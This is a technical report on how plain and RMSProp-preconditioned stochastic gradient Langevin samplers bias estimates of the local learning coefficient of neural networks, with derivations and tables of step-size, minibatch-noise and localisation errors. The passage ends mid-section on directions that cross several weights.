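# Preconditioned and Adaptive Langevin Samplers for Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient

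## The local learning coefficient and how sampling estimates it

The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how degenerate a trained neural network's loss is around its weights, or roughly how freely the weights can change while the network performs almost as well as before. It comes from singular learning theory, the branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe built for models in which many parameter values produce the same behaviour. Researchers cannot calculate the LLC exactly for most networks, so they estimate it by starting a noisy random walk at the trained weights and recording how far the loss rises on average. The algorithm that generates the walk is called a sampler, and the estimate depends on its design. Several recent studies use preconditioned samplers, which give each weight its own step size.

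### Loss, degeneracy and volume

A network's weights form a vector w of d numbers, and its loss measures how badly the network with those weights predicts the data. In this literature the loss is usually the average negative log-likelihood, which covers both squared error and cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models. The empirical loss Lₙ(w) is the average over a dataset of n examples, and the population loss L(w) is the average over the distribution they came from. The definition of the LLC uses L, but in practice only Lₙ is available.

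The Hessian of L at a minimum w₀, the d × d matrix of second derivatives, describes the curvature of the loss there. If all its eigenvalues are positive, the loss curves upward in every direction and the minimum is non-degenerate. At a degenerate minimum at least one eigenvalue is zero, so the loss is flat to second order in some direction. Neural networks have many degenerate minima. In a network of ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise, doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it leaves every prediction unchanged, so each minimum lies on a curve of equally good ones. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025), a benchmark study of samplers, lists other causes, such as a unit that never switches on, whose outgoing weights can take any value without changing the loss.

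To put a number on this, let V(δ) be the volume of the set of weights near w₀ whose loss exceeds L(w₀) by at most δ. As δ shrinks to zero,

V(δ) ≈ c · δ^λ · (−log δ)^(m−1),

where c is a positive constant, m is a positive whole number (the multiplicity) and the exponent λ is the LLC. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, gave this local definition, adapting a global one of Watanabe's.

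In one dimension, the loss L = w² is within δ of its minimum when |w| ≤ δ^(1/2), an interval of length 2δ^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. For L = w⁴ the interval has length 2δ^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. At δ = 0.0001 the first interval is 0.02 wide and the second is 0.2 wide. The flatter minimum has more low-loss weights around it and a smaller LLC. For a non-degenerate minimum in d dimensions, the low-loss region is an ellipsoid with axes that scale as δ^(1/2), so its volume scales as δ^(d/2) and λ = d/2. The size of the curvature changes only the constant c. Degeneracy reduces λ below d/2, and a direction in which the loss does not change adds nothing to λ.

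The logarithm appears when degenerate directions cross. For L = w₁²w₂² with both weights between −1 and 1, the region where L < δ is a cross whose arms widen toward the center. Its area is 2√δ · (2 + log(1/δ)), so λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

### From volume to an average loss

Measuring V(δ) directly is impractical in millions of dimensions, but sampling can estimate λ. Suppose a sampler draws weights near w₀ with probability density proportional to exp(−β̃ · L(w)), where the sampling strength β̃ is large. The volume formula with m = 1 implies that the amount of volume at excess loss t scales as t^(λ−1). Multiplying this by exp(−β̃t) gives a gamma distribution for the excess loss, with shape λ and mean λ/β̃. So λ equals β̃ times the average excess loss, and the constant c drops out. This matches the two examples, where the average of w² under exp(−β̃w²) is 1/(2β̃) and the average of w⁴ under exp(−β̃w⁴)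 is 1/(4β̃).

Since L is unknown, the sampler has to work with Lₙ. The tempered posterior is the distribution with density proportional to

φ(w) · exp(−nβ · Lₙ(w)),

where φ is a prior density over weights and β is the inverse temperature. Setting β = 1 gives the ordinary Bayesian posterior, and a smaller β spreads the distribution out. The sampling strength is β̃ = nβ. The LLC estimate is then

λ̂ = nβ · (E[Lₙ(w)] − Lₙ(w₀)), with β = 1/log n,

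where E averages over the tempered posterior.

The choice of β comes from Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*. The empirical loss differs from the population loss by random noise, and in his proof that noise enters with a factor √β. Lowering β therefore suppresses it. But nβ must still grow with n, or the samples would not concentrate near the minimum. Any β = β₀/log n with a fixed positive β₀ meets both needs. Dividing his main theorem through by log n, for β₀ = 1, gives

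λ̂ = λ + Uₙ · √(λ / (2 log n)) + (a remainder of order 1/log n),

where Uₙ is a random variable with mean zero.

This makes λ̂ asymptotically unbiased, meaning its expected value tends to λ as n goes to infinity. At finite n the guarantee is weak because log n grows slowly and is only 13.8 for a million examples. If the model can represent the true distribution, Uₙ has variance below one, so with a million examples and λ = 1,000 the middle term has a standard deviation of at most about 6, which is small. The remainder is harder to judge. *On the overestimation of widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (2019) restates the result for expected values, but this still leaves a bounded term of unspecified size. That term's contribution to λ̂ only halves when the dataset grows from a million examples to a trillion.

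The theorem also requires that the weights lie in a compact (closed and bounded) set, that the log-likelihood be an analytic function of them, and that its mean and variance near the optimum satisfy an inequality that can fail when the model cannot represent the data. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable this last assumption is for real data. In the local version, w₀ must also have the lowest loss in its neighbourhood and be at least as degenerate as any point there with the same loss. The theorem subtracts the loss at the population minimum, whereas practitioners subtract the loss at the trained weights. Watanabe warns against this substitution in singular models, but Lau and colleagues saw no harm from it in deep linear networks, where exact LLC values are known.

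### The Gaussian pull

A hard boundary around w₀ is awkward for a gradient-based sampler. Lau and colleagues replaced it with a Gaussian prior centred on the starting weights, which makes the sampled density proportional to

exp(−nβ · Lₙ(w) − (γ/2) · ‖w − w₀‖²).

The localisation strength γ sets how strongly the prior pulls the walk back towards w₀. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) gives the usual rule for choosing γ, which is that the sampled region should be large enough to capture the volume of the minimum but small enough to exclude neighbouring minima.

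A Gaussian has unbounded support, so this distribution already falls outside the theorem's compact setting, as Hitchcock and Hoogland acknowledge. Lau and colleagues conjecture that the Gaussian version still recovers the LLC under suitable conditions on γ. They support this with experiments but neither prove it nor state the conditions.

A quadratic loss shows what can go wrong. Along a direction with curvature h, where the loss is hw²/2, the exact contribution to λ is 1/2. With the pull switched on, the average of β̃hw²/2 comes to

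(1/2) · β̃h / (β̃h + γ).

With a million examples β̃ is about 72,000, so at γ = 1 a direction of curvature 1 contributes almost exactly 1/2 to the estimate, while one of curvature 1/72,000 contributes only 1/4. The pull therefore lowers the estimate, and more so in networks with many weakly curved directions. Raising γ lowers it further, until the pull outweighs the loss gradient and the estimate no longer reflects the local geometry.

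### One estimation run

Most estimates use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) or a descendant of it. SGLD changes the weights at each step by

Δw = −(ε/2) · (γ(w − w₀) + β̃g) + √ε · η,

where g is the gradient of the loss on a random minibatch of data, η is a vector of independent standard normal numbers and ε is the step size. The first part, the drift, moves the weights downhill and back towards w₀. The second part is noise. The same ε sets the size of both, and with full-data gradients and infinitely small steps their balance would produce exactly the density above. Finite steps and minibatches each introduce errors.

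Hitchcock and Hoogland's main tests use a million examples, minibatches of 500, γ = 1 and β = 1/log n. The run starts at w₀. At each of 50,000 steps, the program draws a minibatch, computes its loss and gradient, stores the loss and updates the weights. Measuring the loss takes no extra computation because the gradient already requires it.

The stored losses, plotted against the step number, form the loss trace. It starts near Lₙ(w₀), climbs as the noise carries the weights away from the minimum, and levels off when the drift balances the noise. The minibatches add jitter throughout. Including the climb, or burn-in, in the average would lower the estimate, so Hitchcock and Hoogland discard the first 90 per cent of the steps. They average the remaining 5,000 losses, subtract the loss at the start and multiply by nβ. Because nβ is about 72,000, an LLC of 1,000 corresponds to a rise in loss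 of 0.014.

The same factor also multiplies small errors in the starting loss. Lau and colleagues compute that baseline on the whole dataset, while Hitchcock and Hoogland use the first minibatch, which takes less compute but gives a noisier value. Lau and colleagues also advise that the loss trace should be truly flat, since even a slow upward slope can mean a serious underestimate.

Each such run is called a chain. Running several chains from the same w₀ with different random numbers gives a better average and some idea of how much the estimates vary. Hitchcock and Hoogland run one chain per network and use the saved computation on more networks. Agreement between chains is only limited evidence that the estimate is accurate, because chains that all stop too early will agree on the same low value.

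Furman and Lau (2024) point out in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* that SGLD loses its formal guarantee of unbiased sampling because it uses minibatches. To test the effect, they compared it with a reference method, the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm, on a small ReLU network with two hidden layers of twenty units. The reference method computes gradients on the full dataset and accepts or rejects each step to cancel the step-size error. The two methods gave matching estimates on datasets from 100 to 100,000 examples, and SGLD needed much less computation on the large ones. This is good evidence that minibatches introduce little error in a network small enough for the exact method, but larger networks need a different kind of check.

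The update rule also determines how far the chain moves. In a perfectly flat direction, only the noise and the pull act on a weight. Lau and colleagues used ε = 10⁻⁷, γ = 1 and 50,000 steps for networks of about 100,000 weights, so the noise spreads a weight by about √(50,000 × 10⁻⁷), or 0.07, over the run. The target distribution has a spread of 1 in that direction, and the pull needs about 2/(εγ), or 20 million, steps to take effect. The length of the run therefore keeps the chain local in flat directions far more than γ does. This need not spoil the estimate, because a flat direction adds nothing to the loss, but the chain samples a much smaller region than the formula describes. Hitchcock and Hoogland regard the question of what sets this "effective support" as central to explaining why the method works.

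### Why estimate the LLC, and why the sampler matters

The LLC can distinguish networks that have similar training loss. In Bayesian learning, if two solutions a and b fit the data about equally well, their log posterior weights differ by roughly (λ_a − λ_b) · log n, in favour of the more degenerate one. Whether ordinary training has the same preference is a conjecture, but LLC estimates have tracked generalisation in experiments. Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, an image classifier, under different optimiser settings. Most runs reached zero training loss, yet higher learning rates, smaller batches and stronger momentum all went with lower LLC estimates and higher test accuracy. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, studied grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples early and generalises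 abruptly much later. In small networks learning modular addition, LLC estimates made from the training data alone followed the onset of generalisation. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) applies the estimator to reinforcement learning, with regret (the shortfall from the best achievable reward) in place of the loss. The true LLC of a ResNet is unknown, so such work compares estimates made with identical sampler settings.

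Even with identical settings, the estimate still depends on the sampler. Lau and colleagues prove that λ stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates, but plain SGLD lacks this invariance because it uses the same ε for every weight. Doubling the weights into a ReLU unit and halving those out of it leaves the network's function and λ unchanged, but it changes the size of the sampler's steps relative to the weights, so λ̂ can change. Furman and Lau report that proper preconditioning makes the estimate invariant to such rescaling. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) cites another problem, that SGLD needs many passes through the data to equilibrate, as a reason to measure local volume by other means. The settings also still come from trial and error. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026), which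 uses a preconditioned sampler to estimate a related quantity, searches for values of ε, γ and nβ that keep sampling stable at every training checkpoint and leaves the best way of tuning them to future work.

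## How the step size biases a plain Langevin estimate

In a plain SGLD estimate, a large step size ε distorts the distribution that the chain samples, and a small ε makes the chain slow. Both effects appear in a single direction in weight space, where SGLD on a quadratic loss has an exact solution. The derivation and numbers below are original to this report, but published formulas for Gaussian distributions confirm the main step.

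### One direction, solved exactly

Let x be the displacement from w₀ along one direction, and let the loss there be (a/2)x², where a is the curvature. The loss gradient and the Gaussian pull together push x back towards zero with strength k = β̃a + γ. A minibatch gradient also carries a random error ζ. Let c be the variance of ζ after the multiplication by β̃. One SGLD step is then

x_new = (1 − εk/2) · x − (ε/2) · ζ + √ε · η.

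The three terms are independent and the last two have mean zero, so their variances add. If v is the variance of x,

v_new = (1 − εk/2)² · v + ε²c/4 + ε.

Once the chain has settled, v_new equals v, and solving for v gives

v = (1 + εc/4) / (k · (1 − εk/4)).

The average loss in this direction is av/2. The estimator multiplies it by β̃, so the direction adds

(1/2) · (β̃a/k) · (1 + εc/4) / (1 − εk/4)

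to λ̂. The true contribution is 1/2 for any positive curvature.

As ε goes to zero, this reduces to the earlier result (1/2) · β̃a/(β̃a + γ). In *Exploration of the (Non-)asymptotic Bias and Variance of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, Vollmer, Zygalakis and Teh (2015) solved SGLD with a fixed step for a one-dimensional Gaussian posterior. Substituting A = k/2 and gradient variance Var(B) = c/4 into their variance formula gives the one above.

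Each of the three factors multiplying 1/2 comes from a separate error. The factor β̃a/k comes from the localisation error described earlier, which lowers the estimate. The factor 1/(1 − εk/4) comes from discretisation bias. SGLD treats the gradient as constant during each step, which on a quadratic loss spreads the chain too widely and raises the estimate. The factor 1 + εc/4 comes from minibatch noise, which adds to the noise the sampler injects. The drift does not compensate for this extra noise, so this error also raises the estimate.

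The solution assumes that w₀ lies at the bottom of the quadratic. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, analysed a case where it does not, using a linear loss. With slope b, the estimate settles at −β̃²b²/γ. At β̃ = 72,400 and γ = 1, a slope of only 0.001 gives about −5,200. With ε = 10⁻⁷, the chain moves so slowly that the estimate reaches only about −13 after 50,000 steps. Cai concludes that the localisation scale is part of what such a probe measures, particularly at training checkpoints that are not yet minima.

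### Stability and relaxation

Each step multiplies x by 1 − εk/2. When εk exceeds 4, this multiplier is below −1, so every step enlarges the displacement and the chain diverges. As εk approaches 4 from below, the variance goes to infinity. Between 2 and 4, the chain jumps across the minimum at every step but remains stable, with a discretisation factor of 2 at εk = 2 and 4 at εk = 3. Vollmer and colleagues require εk to be at most 2, which rules out the jumping. Plain SGLD uses the same ε in every direction, so the steepest direction sets the limit for the whole network. This limit applies only to quadratic losses. Where the loss grows faster, a step size that is stable near the minimum can still make the chain diverge further out.

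The same multiplier sets the mixing speed. When εk is small, the influence of the starting point shrinks by a factor of e about every 2/(εk) steps. The loss depends on x², so it approaches its settled level twice as fast. If the chain starts at the minimum, the loss has completed about 86 per cent of its rise after 2/(εk) steps. Steeper directions therefore settle in fewer steps. In an exactly flat direction k = γ, and this gives the 2/(εγ) steps mentioned earlier.

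With Hitchcock and Hoogland's settings, β̃ is about 72,400 for a million examples, and γ = 1. Suppose that ε = 10⁻⁵ and that gradients are computed on the full data, so c = 0. In a direction with a = 1, εk is 0.72 and the discretisation factor is 1/(1 − 0.18), or about 1.22, so the direction adds 0.61 when it should add 0.50. It relaxes in about three steps. A direction with a = 10⁻⁴ has almost no discretisation bias, but k is only 8.2, so it needs about 24,000 steps to relax. An exactly flat direction needs 200,000 steps, four times the length of the benchmark's runs.

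With exact gradients, ε = 10⁻⁵ would be a tolerable compromise, though it is somewhat too large for the steep direction and too small for the flat one.

### Minibatch noise is the larger error

The size of c depends on the data. In a likelihood model that can represent the true data distribution, a standard identity says that the variance of the per-example gradient at the optimum equals the curvature a. Averaging over a minibatch of m examples divides this by m, and scaling the gradient by β̃ multiplies it by β̃². So

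c = β̃²a/m.

Minibatch noise adds εc/4 to the numerator of the contribution, and discretisation subtracts εk/4 from the denominator. When γ is small compared with β̃a, the ratio of the first term to the second is c/k ≈ β̃/m, which does not depend on ε or the curvature. The benchmark's batch size is m = 500, so the ratio is about 145.

At ε = 10⁻⁵ and a = 1, εc/4 is 26, so the noise factor is 27 and the direction adds 16.6 to λ̂ instead of 0.5. If discretisation were the only source of error, ε could be as large as about 5 × 10⁻⁶ before the error in this direction passed 10 per cent. With minibatch noise, ε has to be about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to meet the same tolerance. Relaxation is proportionally slower at that step size, taking about 700 steps for the direction a = 1 and about 50 million for an exactly flat one.

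Summing the noise term over all directions gives the total excess in λ̂, apart from the small discretisation factor:

ε · β̃² · (sum of the curvatures) / (8m).

The sum of the curvatures is the trace of the Hessian. λ depends on how many directions have nonzero curvature and how the loss behaves in the others, but not on how large the curvatures are, so this error makes the estimate depend on a quantity that the LLC is meant to exclude. With Lau and colleagues' step size of ε = 10⁻⁷ and the benchmark's n and m, the excess is 0.13 times the trace. If two networks had equal λ and were sampled with identical settings, the one with the sharper minimum would get the higher estimate.

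A larger batch reduces the error, but bringing the ratio β̃/m down to 1 would require batches of about 72,000 examples. Lowering β also reduces the error, and the choice β = 1/log n already does this, since the ordinary posterior (β = 1) would have a ratio of n/m, or 2,000. Setting β much lower than 1/log n strengthens the Gaussian pull relative to the loss and widens the sampled region, so the localisation error grows.

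Evaluating the loss more accurately does not remove the step-size bias. The chain has spread too far, so the loss is higher at the points it visits. Hitchcock and Hoogland record the loss on a minibatch that is independent of the chain's current position, so the error in the recorded loss averages out over the run. Cai's estimator uses the variance of the loss instead of its mean and subtracts the noise in the loss evaluations, but Cai notes that this does not correct any bias in the sampled distribution, whether from finite steps or noisy gradients.

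The identity behind c = β̃²a/m can fail, often in a way that makes the bias smaller. If a network fits every training example exactly, each example's gradient is zero at w₀, so there is no minibatch noise there. Noise appears as the chain moves away from w₀, because the examples then have errors of different sizes. In linear regression with Gaussian inputs, this noise term is about 2λ̂/m times the discretisation term, or 4 times when λ̂ = 1,000 and m = 500. So noiseless data greatly reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. Hitchcock and Hoogland train their deep linear networks on labels with added noise, so their samplers have both the noise present at w₀ and the noise that appears away from it, in a proportion that depends on the variance of the labels.

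Furman and Lau found that SGLD matched an exact reference sampler on a small network, which seems at odds with these figures. But their largest dataset had 100,000 examples, which makes β̃ about eight times smaller than at a million. Because c grows with β̃², the noise term would be about 70 times smaller at the same ε, m and curvature. Their test supports using SGLD at that scale but provides little evidence about runs with much larger β̃.

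### What published analyses of constant-step SGLD found

Brosse, Moulines and Durmus (2018), in *The promises and pitfalls of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, reached a similar conclusion for Bayesian posteriors generally. They proved that with a step size inversely proportional to the number of examples N, which they describe as the usual practice, the variance of SGLD's stationary distribution does not shrink as N grows, although the true posterior's variance shrinks as 1/N. They also proved that for large N this distribution comes close to that of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is the same update without the injected noise. The one-direction formula shows how this happens. At ε = 10⁻⁵ and a = 1, the injected noise supplies only about 1/27 of the chain's variance, and minibatch errors supply the rest.

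Their experiments fit the theory. On a simulated logistic regression with two parameters, they measured the distance between the average of the sampled weights and the optimum for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples. This distance fell in proportion to 1/N with full-data gradients, but levelled off at a constant with SGLD and SGD. On Covertype, a real dataset, the variance of the minibatch gradient grew as N². This matches the β̃² factor in the expression for c, with N in place of β̃ because their posterior is not tempered.

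*The True Cost of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (2017) analyzes the same growth in a Gaussian model. SGLD's estimate of the posterior mean is unbiased in the long run whatever the batch size, but the spread of the samples has an extra term proportional to the squared dataset size divided by the batch size. Although this term can be ignored when only the average weights are needed, it biases an LLC estimate because the excess loss is quadratic in x and so its average depends on the spread.

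Brosse and colleagues suggest shrinking the step as N^(−s) or growing the batch as N^r as the dataset size N increases, where s + r should equal 2. The noise term εβ̃²a/(4m) has the same scaling, since it stays fixed only if m/ε grows as β̃². Either way, the total number of gradient evaluations rises with the size of the dataset.

They also analyse a control variate, a correction that cancels the part of the noise that does not depend on position. At each step the sampler computes the minibatch gradient at the current weights and subtracts the gradient of the same minibatch at a fixed reference point near the optimum. On the simulated logistic regression, this version behaved like the full-gradient sampler. In an LLC run, w₀ is an obvious reference point, and the correction requires a second gradient per step. The noise that grows with distance from w₀ remains, though, and their proofs require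 a strongly convex loss, one with positive curvature in every direction, which a degenerate minimum does not have.

Vollmer and colleagues instead modified SGLD to inject less noise, reducing it by an amount based on the estimated variance of the gradient so that the injected noise and gradient noise together come to about the right total. In one direction, this replaces the error term εc/4 with (εc)²/64, which is much smaller when εc is small but larger once εc exceeds 16. At the benchmark's settings and a = 1, that happens at ε ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻⁶, and at ε = 10⁻⁵ the correction would raise the error term from 26 to about 170. Their calculation for a Gaussian model with 1,000 data points shows the same reversal. With batches of 10, the modified sampler did worse than plain SGLD at large steps and better at small ones, whereas with batches of 200 it was better at every step size they used. In many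 dimensions, the method also needs the covariance matrix of the gradient noise, which is far too large to store for a big network. Samplers with a thermostat adjust for noise of unknown size by changing the friction.

The same study gives a rule for trading bias against run length. For a run of K steps with step size ε, it bounds the mean squared error of an average by a constant times

ε² + 1/(Kε).

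The first part is the squared bias and the second is the variance, which falls as the chain travels farther. The best ε shrinks as K^(−1/3), so a run eight times as long should use half the step size, which halves the typical error. The bound assumes limits on how fast the gradient grows away from the minimum, and Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that deep linear networks with two or more layers violate those limits.

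### Why one step size cannot suit every direction

The table gives the formula's values at the benchmark's settings (β̃ ≈ 72,400, γ = 1, m = 500) and accounts for stopping after 50,000 steps. The correct contribution is 0.50 in every row except the last, where it is zero.

| Curvature a | Relaxation time at ε = 10⁻⁵ (steps) | Added to λ̂ at ε = 10⁻⁵ | Relaxation time at ε = 4 × 10⁻⁸ (steps) | Added to λ̂ at ε = 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
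|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 16.6 | 690 | 0.55 |
| 0.01 | 280 | 0.63 | 69,000 | 0.38 |
| 0.0001 | 24,000 | 0.43 | 6.1 million | 0.007 |
| 0 | 200,000 | 0 | 50 million | 0 |

The larger step samples the shallow directions well but the steep one badly. The smaller step corrects this, but the direction with a = 0.0001 then adds almost nothing to the estimate, because the chain has barely begun to spread along it when the run ends.

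The same formula gives a rough bound on the ratio of the steepest curvature to the shallowest. If we allow a 10 per cent noise error in the steepest direction and require the relaxation time in the shallowest to be no longer than the run, the ratio can be at most 0.2 · Km/β̃, where K is the number of steps. For 50,000 steps and batches of 500, this is about 70. With full-data gradients and the same 10 per cent allowance for discretisation error, it would be about 9,000. The maximum ratio grows only in proportion to the length of the run.

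Raising γ does not correct the estimate for shallow directions. At ε = 10⁻⁵, raising γ to 100 shortens the relaxation time of an exactly flat direction from 200,000 steps to 2,000, but the direction with a = 0.0001 then adds only 0.03 to the estimate.

Errors of opposite sign can also cancel. In the table, the excess of 16.1 from one steep direction would offset the loss from about 32 shallow directions that contribute nothing. Hitchcock and Hoogland found that every sampler they tested had an average error near zero at some step size. For plain SGLD, a significant fraction of runs diverged at those step sizes. An average error near zero is therefore weak evidence that SGLD is sampling the right distribution.

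An exactly flat direction adds nothing to the loss, but exploring it slowly can still bias the estimate if the curvature in the other directions changes along it, as it often does at a degenerate minimum. Take L = u²v²/2 and start the chain at the origin, where two lines of minima cross. The curvature along u is v², which is zero at the start. If the chain stayed at v = 0, the loss would remain zero however far it moved along u, and so would the estimate. The loss becomes positive only once the chain has moved along both directions.

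The true λ here is 1/2. With β̃ = 72,400 and γ = 1, the exact average over the target distribution gives an estimate of about 0.42, because the logarithm in the volume formula still matters at this β̃. Cai reports the same kind of shortfall for u²v². SGLD gives a much lower estimate when it starts from the origin with full-data gradients and ε = 4 × 10⁻⁸. After 50,000 steps, the injected noise has spread each weight by at most √(50,000 × 4 × 10⁻⁸), or about 0.045, so the average loss is at most 2 × 10⁻⁶ and the estimate at most 0.15. The estimate is this low only because the chain moved too little along directions that looked flat at the start.

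Hitchcock and Hoogland's most degenerate test points are of this type, since many families of optimal weights intersect there. Plain SGLD underestimated the LLC at those points, and raising the step size did not help much because more runs failed numerically. Slow movement along flat directions would produce this pattern, though their experiment does not isolate the cause. A sampler that gives each weight its own step size could take short steps in steep directions and long ones in flat directions, if those directions line up with individual weights.

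## RMSProp preconditioning: one step size per weight

RMSProp is a method for training neural networks that divides each weight's step by the recent typical size of that weight's gradient. *Preconditioned Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2016) applies the same rule to SGLD, so that each weight has its own step size for both the drift and the injected noise. Li, Chen and colleagues called the method pSGLD, and Hitchcock and Hoogland call it RMSPropSGLD. It needs little more compute than plain SGLD and stores one extra number per weight. It partly evens out steep and flat directions, but only when those directions line up with individual weights.

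### The algorithm

The version in Hitchcock and Hoogland's appendix keeps a running average v of each weight's squared gradient, starting at 1. One step of the sampler goes as follows.

1. Draw a minibatch of m examples and compute the average loss gradient g.
2. For each weight i, update the running average: vᵢ ← b · vᵢ + (1 − b) · gᵢ².
3. Compute the weight's own step size: εᵢ = ε / (√vᵢ + s).
4. Draw a standard normal number ηᵢ and change the weight by Δwᵢ = −(εᵢ/2) · (γ(wᵢ − w₀,ᵢ) + β̃gᵢ) + √εᵢ · ηᵢ.

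The decay rate b lies between 0 and 1, and at b = 0.99 the average mostly reflects the last hundred steps or so. The stability constant s is a small positive number that prevents division by zero. The last line is the plain SGLD update with εᵢ in place of ε, so the preconditioner G is a diagonal matrix with entries 1/(√vᵢ + s).

Li and colleagues start v at 0 and use b = 0.99 and s = 10⁻⁵ by default. Their full algorithm adds a correction term Γ to the drift because G changes as the chain moves, but they drop Γ in practice, and Hitchcock and Hoogland's version omits it. Hitchcock and Hoogland don't list b or s among their settings, so the calculations below use Li and colleagues' defaults. Step 3 of Hitchcock and Hoogland's pseudocode uses v̂ without defining it. In their Adam-like sampler, v̂ means v/(1 − bᵗ) at step t, which is practically equal to v after several hundred steps.

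### Why one factor must multiply all three terms

Suppose for now that G is constant. Take a single weight x and measure it in new units, y = x/√G. Let U(x) be the negative logarithm of the target density, which here is β̃L plus the localisation penalty. The slope of U with respect to y is √G times its slope with respect to x, so a plain Langevin step in y is

Δy = −(ε/2) · √G · U′(x) + √ε · η.

Multiplying both sides by √G gives

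Δx = −(ε/2) · G · U′(x) + √(εG) · η,

which is the preconditioned step. A sampler with a constant G is therefore plain Langevin sampling in different units, and it has the same target distribution. Hird and Livingstone (2023), in *Quantifying the effectiveness of linear preconditioning in Markov chain Monte Carlo*, point out that the same equivalence holds for other standard samplers and for any fixed positive definite matrix, not only a diagonal one.

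The formulas for the bias and relaxation time of plain SGLD also carry over, with εG in place of ε for each weight.

The argument fails if G multiplies only some of the terms. For a quadratic loss and small steps, the variance of x is the noise factor divided by the total strength of the pull. For a curvature of 10⁻⁴ at the benchmark's settings (β̃ ≈ 72,400, γ = 1), the correct target distribution contributes 0.44 to λ̂. With G = 10, the contribution becomes 4.4 if G multiplies only the noise, 0.05 if it multiplies only the loss gradient, and 0.21 if it multiplies only the localisation. Applying G only to the localisation is equivalent to giving each weight its own γ, with the largest γ on the flattest weights.

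### What the running average measures

Li and colleagues argue intuitively that flat regions have small gradients and curved regions have large ones, so dividing by the gradient's size gives longer steps in flat directions. Near a minimum, however, the average gradient is close to zero everywhere, and most of v comes from minibatch noise.

To see this, take a weight with curvature a, and suppose that the chain has settled into its target distribution and that γ is small compared with β̃a. The full-data gradient is ax, and x has variance of about 1/(β̃a), so the average of (ax)² is a/β̃. The noise adds a/m, by the identity used for plain SGLD, in which the variance of the per-example gradient equals the curvature. So

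v ≈ a/β̃ + a/m.

At the benchmark's settings the second term is about 145 times the first, and more than 99 per cent of v is noise.

Both terms are proportional to a, so v still tracks the curvature as long as the identity holds. If a squared-error loss omits the usual factor of 1/(2σ²), where σ² is the variance of the label noise, the noise term becomes 2σ²a/m. This changes the size of v but not its dependence on a. If the model cannot represent the data, the identity can fail, and the loss can be nearly flat along a weight whose gradient is noisy. RMSProp then gives that weight a short step, because gradient noise increases v even when the slope is small.

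### The square-root effect

Under the identity, √v is about √(a/m), so G ≈ √(m/a) as long as s is much smaller than √v. Each weight's step size is then proportional to 1/√a. In the rescaled units, the curvature is Ga ≈ √(ma), so a spread of 10⁴ in the curvatures becomes 10².

The table repeats the earlier calculation for plain SGLD and adds RMSPropSGLD with ε = 1.8 × 10⁻⁹. At this base step, the steepest weight has the same effective step as in plain SGLD at ε = 4 × 10⁻⁸, and so the same noise error of about 10 per cent. Both chains run for 50,000 steps. The correct contribution is 0.50 in every row except the last.

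| Curvature a | G | Relaxation time, plain SGLD (steps) | Relaxation time, RMSPropSGLD (steps) | Added to λ̂, plain SGLD | Added to λ̂, RMSPropSGLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 690 | 690 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 0.01 | 220 | 69,000 | 6,900 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| 0.0001 | 2,200 | 6.1 million | 62,000 | 0.007 | 0.35 |
| 0 | 100,000 | 50 million | 11,000 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the gain is in the third row, where plain SGLD recovers almost none of the contribution and RMSPropSGLD recovers about 70 per cent. Part of the remaining shortfall comes from the Gaussian pull, which would hold the contribution at 0.44 even in an endless run. RMSProp also raises the largest curvature ratio that a run can handle from about 70 to the square of that, about 4,800.

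The noise bias still depends on how sharp the minimum is. Summed over all weights, the excess in λ̂ is now

ε · β̃² · (sum of the square roots of the curvatures) / (8√m),

whereas plain SGLD has the sum of the curvatures themselves. If one network's minimum is 100 times as sharp as another's and their LLCs are equal, the excess is 10 times as large instead of 100.

RMSProp makes the same half-correction for the ReLU rescaling from the first section. Doubling the weights into a unit while halving those out of it divides the curvature along the incoming weights by four. To match, the noise added to those weights would have to double in size, which requires multiplying G by four, but RMSProp only doubles G. It therefore provides only part of the invariance that Furman and Lau attribute to proper preconditioning.

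Full correction would need a step proportional to 1/a, and so to 1/v instead of 1/√v. In support of this, Hird and Livingstone cite a result that the fixed preconditioner maximizing the average squared distance a Langevin sampler moves per step is the inverse of the matrix of average products of gradient components. These are gradients of the full log density, without minibatch noise. RMSProp keeps only the diagonal of a similar matrix and takes its square root.

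The stability constant s can undo much of the benefit. G cannot exceed 1/s, and it hardly varies between weights once s is larger than √v. In the table's first row, √v is 0.045. If s were 0.1, the weights with a = 1 and a = 0.0001 would have G = 6.9 and G = 10.0, and the spread in curvature would fall only from 10,000 to about 6,900. The sampler would be close to plain SGLD with a step about ten times the nominal ε.

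The last row concerns how far the chain travels. In an exactly flat direction, plain SGLD does not move far before the run ends, but RMSPropSGLD with s = 10⁻⁵ reaches the full spread of 1 that the Gaussian pull allows at γ = 1. This brings the chain closer to the density in the formula. But it makes the result depend more on γ, and a chain that moves this far may leave the neighbourhood whose LLC it should measure.

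### When steep and flat directions cross several weights

The calculation so far assumes that each steep or flat direction is a single weight. Consider instead a loss on two weights,

L = (w₁ + w₂)²/4 + 10⁻⁴ · (w₁ − w₂)²/4.

The loss has curvature 1 in the direction where both weights increase together and 10⁻⁴ in the direction where one increases as the other decreases. Both directions lie at 45 degrees to the weight axes, so the curvature along each weight is the same, about 0.5. The gradient noise is also the same for both weights. Apart from random fluctuations, they therefore get the same v and the same G of about 32, which makes the sampler plain SGLD with a larger ε. The ratio of curvatures stays at 10,000, and at a 10 per cent noise error the shallow direction again needs about 6 million steps to relax.

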